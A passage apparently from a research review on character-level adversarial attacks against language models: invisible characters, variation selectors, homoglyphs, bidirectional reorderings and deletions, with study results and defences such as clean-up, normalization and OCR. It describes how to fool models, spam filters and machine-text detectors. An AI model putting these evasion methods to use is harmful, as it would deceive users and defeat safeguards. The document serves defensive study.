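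Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process with activation patching, the method that Dangal and Shakya recommend. They used pairs of split words that share a piece. Llama 2 7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Late in the network, the cosine similarity between the vector of the last piece and the vector of the intact word was 0.91 for "poor" and 0.48 for "error", where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

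They then copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful word into the failed one. In layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), this closed 53% of the gap on average over 6,409 pairs. The model then rebuilt "poor" from the tokens of "error". In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same copying closed only about 6% of the gap.

Pairs with the same beginning gave the opposite result. For "folder" (split into "fo" and "lder") and "food" (split into "fo" and "od"), copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention apparently carries information about the start of the word to its last piece, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece. In longer words, the information passes through the middle pieces. The model closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces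 and by layer 6 for words in six pieces.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models. Models that encode relative positions by rotating their query and key vectors, as Llama does, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. Whether the process succeeds also depends on where the word is split. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" worked like the intact word, but after "advance" and "d" the model predicted "raft" or "iet", as though the d began "draft" or "diet".

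Neither study put anything between the pieces. An invisible character moves the pieces several positions apart and puts byte fragments in the positions that could relay information between them. It may also interrupt the intermediate steps of rebuilding a word, since *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to rebuild longer and longer beginnings of a word before the whole. A model's ability to read "mon" and "ey" as "money" is therefore not yet evidence that it can do so with noise between them.

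### Invisible characters after every letter

In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three variation selectors after every character, including spaces, in the school maths problems of GSM8K. This is the retitled version of their paper on maths problems fed to Qwen3-32B one character at a time. They drew the selectors at random from all 256 and left the general instruction before each problem clean. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each of ten of their fourteen model configurations. "Thinking" means that the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

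| Model | Clean | One selector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 53.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
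| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The running text of the paper attaches the figure of 57.5% to three selectors, but the full results show that it belongs to one.

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved seven problems in ten when the noise outnumbered the visible characters three to one, a ratio that was much higher in tokens. Most of the other models scored close to zero at that level. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen models are consistently more robust. That holds for the largest ones, but with one selector Qwen3-14B did worse than both the 8B model and the 4B model, which scored 15.1%. The model family matters more than size here. Llama-3.1-70B did worse than Qwen3-8B, even though Llama's tokenizer produces relatively few tokens per selector. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more robust.

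### The split and the noise

To separate the effect of splitting words from that of the stray tokens, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean problems with every character as its own token. They also cut each word at a random place and tokenized the two halves separately. The table compares these results with the effect of one selector per character.

| Model | Normal tokens | Words cut at random | Single characters | One selector per character |
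|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 93.2 | 88.3 | 10.0 |

Splitting alone lowers Qwen3-30B's score by about 3 points, while the selectors lower it by 51. For Llama the figures are 5 and 84. Almost all the damage in these models therefore comes from the noise tokens. But the smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0% when it received single characters, so the ability to rebuild words from letters seems to grow with model size.

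The variety of the inserted characters matters as well as their number. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted variation selector was the same, but 2.2% when Zhuo and colleagues drew from all 256. The number of stray tokens was roughly the same in both conditions. They don't state how many selectors per character this comparison used, but it was presumably three, since the model solved 43.4% with one per character from the full set. A repeated pattern is apparently much easier to ignore, which helps attackers because they can vary the characters with no extra effort.

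Zhuo and colleagues also replaced the selectors with the visible letter A. With one A after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than with two As. This happened because the tokenizer often merges a single A with the letter beside it, so the original letter no longer has its own token. When they forced the tokenizer to treat every character separately, the anomaly disappeared. Invisible characters usually leave the visible letters as separate, familiar tokens, so in this respect they disrupt tokenization less than visible ones do.

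How a model ignores the selectors is less clear. Zhuo and colleagues examined the attention heads (the parallel attention computations within each layer) of Qwen3-14B on text with three selectors per character, and found some heads that attend mostly to the ordinary characters. A simple calculation shows how selective such a head must be. Suppose it gives every letter the same score and every noise token a score that is lower by Δ. With m noise tokens per letter, the letters together receive the share

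1 / (1 + m · exp(−Δ))

If letters and noise tokens have equal attention scores, the letters get 20% of the attention when there are four noise tokens per letter and 8% when there are twelve. If the letters score 2 higher, these shares rise to 65% and 38%, and if they score 4 higher, to 93% and 82%. So a head that scores the noise moderately lower can work with one selector per character and fail with three, and many models in the table show that pattern.

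But Qwen3-14B, the model with the selective heads, solved 0.3% of the problems with three selectors. These heads may be necessary for reading the noisy text, but they are not sufficient. Switching them off in a model that succeeds would test whether they contribute, but nobody has done this.

Zhuo and colleagues also compared the hidden states, the vectors that each layer produces, for clean and noisy versions of the same text, using cosine similarity at the end of each complete word. The similarity fell as the text grew longer, which would not happen if the model had learned a rule such as "skip every selector".

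Accuracy declined in the same way. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game player before each problem, in a short, a medium and a long version. Without noise, the long story barely affected Qwen3-30B, which solved 93.2% of the problems. With one selector after every character, the model solved 43.4% without a story and 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% with the short, medium and long stories. With typing errors instead, it often did better with a story than without one.

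Models can recover some of the lost accuracy even if the text is not cleaned first. In two thirds of its answers to problems with one selector per character, Qwen3-30B first wrote out a clean version of the problem, though often with mistakes. When the clean version was correct, 93% of the final answers were correct, compared with 33% when the model did not write one. Telling the model to remove the invisible characters raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. The same example raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. With three selectors per character, however, Qwen3-30B reached only 8.5% even with the example.

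In the clean versions, the models wrote "the" as one token rather than as t, h and e, even after an example that spelled words out character by character. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model has already recovered the word internally before writing, so the rewriting helps it understand the whole problem rather than the individual words.

The variation selectors in these tests carry no message, but models can sometimes read information encoded in invisible characters, particularly when they can run code. Graves (2026) found this in *Reverse CAPTCHA* with models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

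### Shuffled letters and typing errors

Two further tests by Zhuo and colleagues resemble reorderings and deletions but use no control characters. In one, they shuffled all the letters within a word. In the other, they gave a word four errors in turn: a missing letter, a wrong letter, two swapped letters and an extra letter. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when they altered every word of three or more letters in each of these ways.

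| Model | Clean | Every word shuffled | Four errors in every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 90.4 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 71.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 40.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 35.8 | 6.9 |

People can hardly read the shuffled text, yet DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points. A shuffled word keeps all its letters, and few other words have exactly the same letters, so the original can usually still be identified. This may not be possible when a word has lost one letter and gained two false ones. When Zhuo and colleagues applied the four errors separately, missing letters did the most harm and extra letters the least.

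This evidence suggests that strong models can read most words damaged by a deletion or a reordering, as long as the context supports the right reading. Context could not, in principle, protect the numbers in these maths problems this way, but Zhuo and colleagues altered only words made of letters. The results for missing letters don't apply to hidden attacks, which never remove a visible letter.

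### The four classes on source code

In its JavaScript test, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* applied all four classes to 300 programs from the practice site LeetCode and tested three OpenAI models on them. Each model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a program matched a task description. The changes started at the beginning of each program and covered 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it. For invisible characters, the researchers put a zero-width non-joiner after each character in that part. For homoglyphs, they replaced only the characters that have a true look-alike. For reorderings, they reversed the whole part, and for deletions, they put an "a" and a backspace before each character.

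The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers over all five budgets, which comes to 1,500 questions per class and model.

| Model | Clean | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Reorderings | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 100 | 54.6 | 70.9 | 43.7 | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 100 | 57.7 | 69.2 | 33.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The classes have the same order of severity for both GPT-3.5 models, from homoglyphs as the mildest to deletions as the worst. In the 2026 test of spam filters, homoglyphs hurt most BERT-type models much more than invisible characters did. The difference arises partly because a homoglyph budget of 100% replaces only characters that have a look-alike, while the other budgets cover every character. Byte-level tokenizers also keep a word with one foreign letter from becoming a single unknown token.

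The strong effect of deletions fits what happened when Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter A. In the stored form of a word such as "return", the decoy for each letter comes directly after the previous letter, so the tokenizer can merge r with the a that follows it. The original letters then no longer have separate tokens, and the backspaces add more noise. The researchers did not print the tokens, so this explanation is untested.

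Reordering, the other class that scored badly, leaves the beginning of the program backwards. No JavaScript engine would run that text, so "No" is as defensible an answer here as for the programs with decoys.

GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time, whatever the class and budget. The researchers think OpenAI added a deterministic safeguard that detects special characters and makes the model reject the code. That is possible, but a fixed rule should leave no exceptions, and GPT-4o answered "Yes" to 51 of the 6,000 altered prompts. The model may instead have learned to distrust such text, or failed to read it.

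The design can't distinguish these possibilities, since the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A model could score 100% by always saying "Yes" without considering the code, or zero by rejecting anything unusual even if it understood the code. Pairing some altered programs with the wrong description would have shown whether the GPT-3.5 models' "Yes" answers reflect comprehension, and asking for explanations of the code would have shown whether GPT-4o's "No" answers reflect a failure to understand it. The drop in score from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is therefore not evidence that the newer model understands altered code less well. A reviewer who wants to keep disguised code out of a project would probably prefer GPT-4o's behaviour.

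### Homoglyphs in computer science homework

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* studied homoglyphs as a way for teachers to stop students from pasting homework into a chatbot. Replacing letters at random hardly worked. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a textbook question about rational and irrational numbers even when nearly every character was a look-alike and people had trouble reading it, because the question was famous enough for the models to restore it from memory. When the researchers deleted "rational" from "a nonzero rational number", which makes the statement false, the models put the word back without comment.

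They exploited this habit by slightly changing a question, for example from "the product of x and y" to "the product of 7x and y". They then asked the chatbot to identify various look-alikes of the digit 7 until they found one that people read easily but the chatbot did not recognise, and put that character in the question. ChatGPT proved the familiar theorem about x and y, leaving out the 7. In another question, they changed the capacity of a jug from the textbook's 8 gallons to 6, using a look-alike for the 6. Gemini's answer began with an 8-gallon jug.

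For these models, a look-alike character that the model cannot identify works much like an unknown token. When it replaces a digit, its bytes are in the vocabulary but carry no information about that digit, so the model substitutes whatever its training text makes likely. A look-alike is therefore more dangerous in place of a digit than inside a word, where the remaining letters are usually enough to identify the word.

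The researchers applied the method to 69 questions from a discrete mathematics course, most of them from a standard textbook. They don't name the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini they used. The table gives the effort each model required.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question, mean | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Attempts per question, maximum | 5 | 12 |
| Characters changed, mean | 3.09 | 3.01 |
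| Characters changed, maximum | 10 | 10 |

They report that they could make the models fail on every question. Since they kept trying until they succeeded, this success rate applies to a persistent attacker who knows the model's weak spots. The smallest number of changed characters was zero, which suggests that rewording alone was sometimes enough. The paper doesn't report results for the same reworded questions in ordinary digits, which would show how much of the failure the look-alikes caused.

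Replacing more characters with look-alikes did not always do more harm. One problem was to find a formula for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. When the researchers replaced every numerator with a look-alike of 7, ChatGPT treated the character as π, moved it outside the sum and found the right formula for the rest. When they replaced only the first numerator, ChatGPT treated the character as a display error and solved the textbook version, so its answer was wrong for the problem a person would read.

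## Restoring the original tokens before the model reads them

Repairing a text before the tokenizer cuts it up is the cheapest defence against hidden changes, and it also helps to locate the damage. Suppose a clean-up c turns the original text x and the altered text p(x) into the same string. If the model f always gives the same output for the same input, then

f(c(p(x))) = f(c(x))

and the attack achieves nothing, however badly the model copes with strange tokens. The cost is any difference between f(c(x)) and f(x), because the clean-up also runs on honest text.

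If restoring the original tokens fully corrects the model's error, this shows only that the changed string caused it. Partial repairs are more informative. For example, reorderings still fooled some BERT models after the control characters were removed from the text.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how much a simple clean-up recovers. They altered 2,160 English texts, two thirds of them human-written, and ran nine detectors of machine-written text on them. Their clean-up deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike characters using a list of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC, a Unicode procedure that merges variant forms of a character. The table gives the similarity to the original text, based on shared three-character sequences, where 1 is a perfect match.

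| Change | Altered text | After the clean-up | Texts restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |
| Synonyms for about a fifth of the words | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% |

After the clean-up, the detectors caught as much of the machine-written text that had contained zero-width characters as of the unaltered text, and 86% to 104% as much of the text that had contained homoglyphs. One detector, which scores how probable a text is under a language model, had wrongly flagged 98.5% of the human texts with zero-width characters. Afterward it flagged 1.0%, the rate its threshold was set to allow.

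Many homoglyph texts still contained a foreign letter after repair because the attack sometimes replaces a capital I with a Cyrillic look-alike (U+0406) that the table lacks. A few leftover letters evidently have little effect on these detectors. In a second collection, where the attack also replaced whole words, detection recovered to only 16% to 91% of its normal level, presumably because character-level repair cannot restore those words.

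### Stripping invisible characters

The input check that Pajola and Conti proposed in *Fall of Giants* either rejects a text that contains non-printable characters or deletes those characters. They tested deletion on VADER, the word-scoring program, with their 1,094 hateful sentences. The median negativity score was 0.35 for the original sentences and 0 for both altered versions. After deletion, the scores had the same distribution as those of the original sentences. Pajola and Conti left out the results for the commercial services because the remedy was so simple. That seems fair, since deleting the inserted characters restores the original string, as long as the original contained no non-printable characters.

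Some original texts contain invisible characters, and removing them can change the text's meaning or appearance. In Persian, the same six letters spell "names of" or, with a zero-width non-joiner after the fourth, "a letter" (the kind one posts). Many emoji are also sequences held together by the zero-width joiner. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) lists several, including the black bird, which consists of a bird (U+1F426), a joiner (U+200D) and a black square (U+2B1B). Without the joiner, the reader sees a bird next to a square. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales become plain black flags when their tag characters are removed.

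This damage matters little if the software cleans only the copy that a classifier reads, but a translator or chatbot that copies parts of its input into its answer would pass the damage on to the user.

Emoji are one reason Graves recommends filtering the specific patterns that hidden messages use rather than whole Unicode categories. But such a filter would miss a single zero-width space in "money", because the space carries no message. A better rule for this attack would keep a joiner between two emoji, or between letters of a script that uses it, and delete it between Latin letters.

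*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, a 2022 paper that covers tricks found in public Facebook posts, uses a method that needs no list of invisible characters. The software looks for words with the same character between all their letters, so it catches both "l i k e" and the same word with zero-width characters between its letters. It would miss a single character inserted in the middle of a word.

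### Putting reordered text back in display order

Deleting the override from the bank sentence doesn't restore the right account number. Boucher recommends running Unicode's bidirectional algorithm on the input and storing the characters in the order they would appear on screen. The software can then delete the control characters, and the model receives "Send money to account 1234" with its usual tokens.

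This works for English, but saving Hebrew or Arabic letters from left to right would spell every word backwards. The software would have to reverse those passages, but several stored texts can produce the same display. It is probably safer to resolve the controls only in texts without right-to-left letters and issue a warning for the rest.

A long reversed passage also has no single display order, because the algorithm reverses each line separately and the line breaks depend on the width of the screen. An account number usually fits on one line, so it avoids this problem.

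Boucher also suggests that programs with a graphical interface strip the controls from the text they show the user. The user would then see account 4321 before sending the sentence to the translator. The model's input would still be wrong, but the user would have a chance to notice.

### Applying or rejecting deletion controls

To apply a backspace, software removes it together with the character before it, so "fov⌫J⌫ol" becomes "fool" again. This has to happen before any clean-up that strips control characters, as BERT's does, because once the backspaces are gone, software can't tell that the v and the J should be deleted.

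Even this rule doesn't match every display. It removes a decoy at the end of a text, which a terminal leaves on the screen, and it removes decoys that a browser shows. Since the right repair depends on where the person read the text, rejecting the text is often better. Boucher suspects that few applications have a legitimate use for deletion characters in model input.

The carriage return is the exception. Windows ends each line of a text file with a carriage return and a line feed, so a filter that rejected every carriage return would reject ordinary files. The filter should convert those pairs into single line breaks and then look for any remaining carriage returns.

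### Why NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а alone

Programmers often use Unicode normalization to remove look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four forms. NFD and NFC merge only canonical equivalents, which are different encodings of the same character that should always look identical. NFKD and NFKC also merge compatibility equivalents, which are variants of one character that may look different, such as a raised 5 and an ordinary 5. NFD and NFKD split accented letters into a letter and its accent, while NFC and NFKC join them where possible.

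| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é (U+00E9) | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| ﬁ, a single joined character (U+FB01) | ﬁ | ﬁ | f + i | f + i |
| Raised 5 (U+2075) | ⁵ | ⁵ | 5 | 5 |
| Bold mathematical 7 (U+1D7D5) | unchanged | unchanged | 7 | 7 |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Unicode normalization looks up each character in a table of decompositions, replaces it with its entry if it has one, puts the accents in a fixed order and, for the C forms, recombines letters with their accents. The table replaces the ligature ﬁ with f followed by i, but it has no entry for the Cyrillic а, so "pаypal" spelled with that letter keeps its code points.

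Unicode normalization doesn't convert the Cyrillic а to the Latin a because the Consortium treats characters as equivalent only if they represent the same abstract character. The two letters look alike but belong to different alphabets. The Cyrillic р makes this clearer, since it looks like a Latin p but stands for an r sound. Later versions of Unicode won't change this, because the Consortium guarantees that existing characters will always normalize in the same way. Microsoft also warns developers, in *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings*, that normalization can't remove every alternative representation.

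NFKC is still useful against some homoglyphs, and would turn the bold mathematical seven into an ordinary 7. But it can also corrupt numbers in legitimate text, turning "2⁵" into "25" and "5¼" into "51⁄4". The Consortium warns against applying it blindly. Di Cristofaro also found that it alters 31 emoji, including the trademark sign, which becomes the letters TM.

### Mapping look-alikes to common letters

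Replacing the Cyrillic а with the Latin a therefore requires a separate table. Unicode's confusables list includes the pair, but it is part of *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2025), a standard for detecting possible security problems. As paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the list is meant for checking whether one name imitates another, not for rewriting text.

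Shill and Nandi compared their table of 47 pairs with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's list that map to an ordinary English letter, digit or symbol. Unicode's list changed 15% of the clean texts and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more clean human text. The shorter table changed 3% and did not increase false flags for any detector. One cause is that Unicode's list maps many characters to a single letter, so a look-alike of a capital I comes back as a lowercase l and "It" becomes "lt".

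The short table suits English, but it would damage Russian text. The Russian word "папа" contains two letters that look like a Latin a. Replacing them with the Latin letter would mix two alphabets in one word, as a homoglyph attack does.

Boucher suggests checking one word at a time. People often use two languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word, so software can find the main alphabet of each mixed word and convert the stray letters to it. "pаypal" has five Latin letters and one Cyrillic one and becomes "paypal", while "папа" is entirely Cyrillic and stays as it is. If software discarded mixed words instead, an attacker could delete any word by altering one letter. Conversion misses lookalikes whose letters all come from the same alphabet, such as "paypaI" with a capital i, or "рау" in three Cyrillic letters, which looks like "pay".

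A clean-up based on a list of characters covers only what its author thought of. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares two clean-ups on the same attacks, including a group of Unicode tricks. The narrower one, fixed before the results on new attacks existed, reduced the effect of these tricks from 36.2% to 25.2%. The broader one deletes all format and control characters and variation selectors, applies NFKC, and replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. It reduced the effect from 36.2% to 2.3%, partly because its author already knew the new attacks when writing it. An attacker can still search for a character that neither clean-up covers.

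### Reading the text from a picture

Drawing the text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR) requires no list. Boucher and colleagues tested this method on the Fairseq English-to-French translator, using the 500 altered sentences per class their search had already produced. A Python program applied the control characters, the image library Pillow drew each sentence in the font Unifont, and the recognition program Tesseract, fine-tuned on that font, turned the image back into text.

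OCR with Tesseract completely countered invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and most of the homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misreads clean text. Tesseract misreads homoglyphs more often, so the defence weakens as their number grows.

OCR probably contributes less to the defence than these results suggest. The Python program had already resolved the reorderings and deletions before Tesseract ran, and a text-only program could do the same without the 6.2% loss. Only homoglyphs need recognition by shape, and the method is weakest on them. The search also ran against the undefended translator, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

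Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) tested that missing attacker in *When Vision Fails*. They added up to five combining accents, which attach a mark to the letter before them, and searched for the most harmful places to put them while the defence was running. The recognition program was Microsoft's TrOCR. They also attacked a translator that reads pictures of text directly and CANINE, a Google model that reads single code points. chrF scores a translation by the character sequences it shares with a reference.

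| System | Measure | Clean | Five accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairseq translator behind OCR | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| IBM's toxicity classifier behind OCR | % correct | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| German-to-English translator that reads pictures | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

These accents are visible, so they don't meet the strict definition of a hidden change, but they hardly affect people's understanding. In a survey with 194 usable responses, between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants correctly judged the toxicity of each of six sentences that had fooled the classifier.

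Boucher, Blessing and colleagues propose deleting the combining marks from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text, and say that this fully removes the threat. It would stop their attack, which used only marks from that range. They count 256 combining marks in Unicode, but the range holds 112, so an attacker could try the others if the font supports them. The deletion also harms languages that depend on accents if the software first splits accented letters into letters and marks, as NFD does. The French words "péché" (sin) and "pêche" (peach) would both become "peche".

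Pictures also have drawbacks that text doesn't. The developer must choose a font, a font size and a fixed image size, and publish them with the model. Longer texts must be split into several pictures, and a split in the middle of a word can make the word harder to recognise.

### Changing the model instead

Adding invisible characters to the vocabulary removes the unknown token but not the other damage. A zero-width space still splits a word such as "money", even when the vocabulary has an entry for that character. Boucher expects the model to perform worse anyway, because such tokens are rare in its training text. The bank sentence would still contain 4321. The new entry also needs a trained vector, which requires further training on text that contains the character.

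Models that read bytes or code points have no word pieces for an attacker to break, but they still receive any inserted characters, and a Cyrillic а still differs from a Latin a. CANINE's result shows that reading single code points doesn't protect against unfamiliar ones. Tests by Zhuo and colleagues with variation selectors suggest the same.

Training on altered text helps more, but it also has limits. In 2019, Eger and colleagues tested it against look-alike characters, along with character vectors made from pictures and a rule-based repair. All three improved the models substantially, but none fully restored their clean-text performance. Like a clean-up, the training also has to anticipate the attack, as *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* showed with spam filters and homoglyphs. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to recognise characters that people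 can no longer read.

Cleaning can interfere with training. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text whose developers at first cleaned both the training texts and the texts to be classified. Cleaning the training texts removed altered examples that the model could have learned from. The final version is trained on the raw texts, and cleaning happens only at the time of use, which adds negligible computation. The model has therefore had some training on the kinds of alterations that the cleaning misses.
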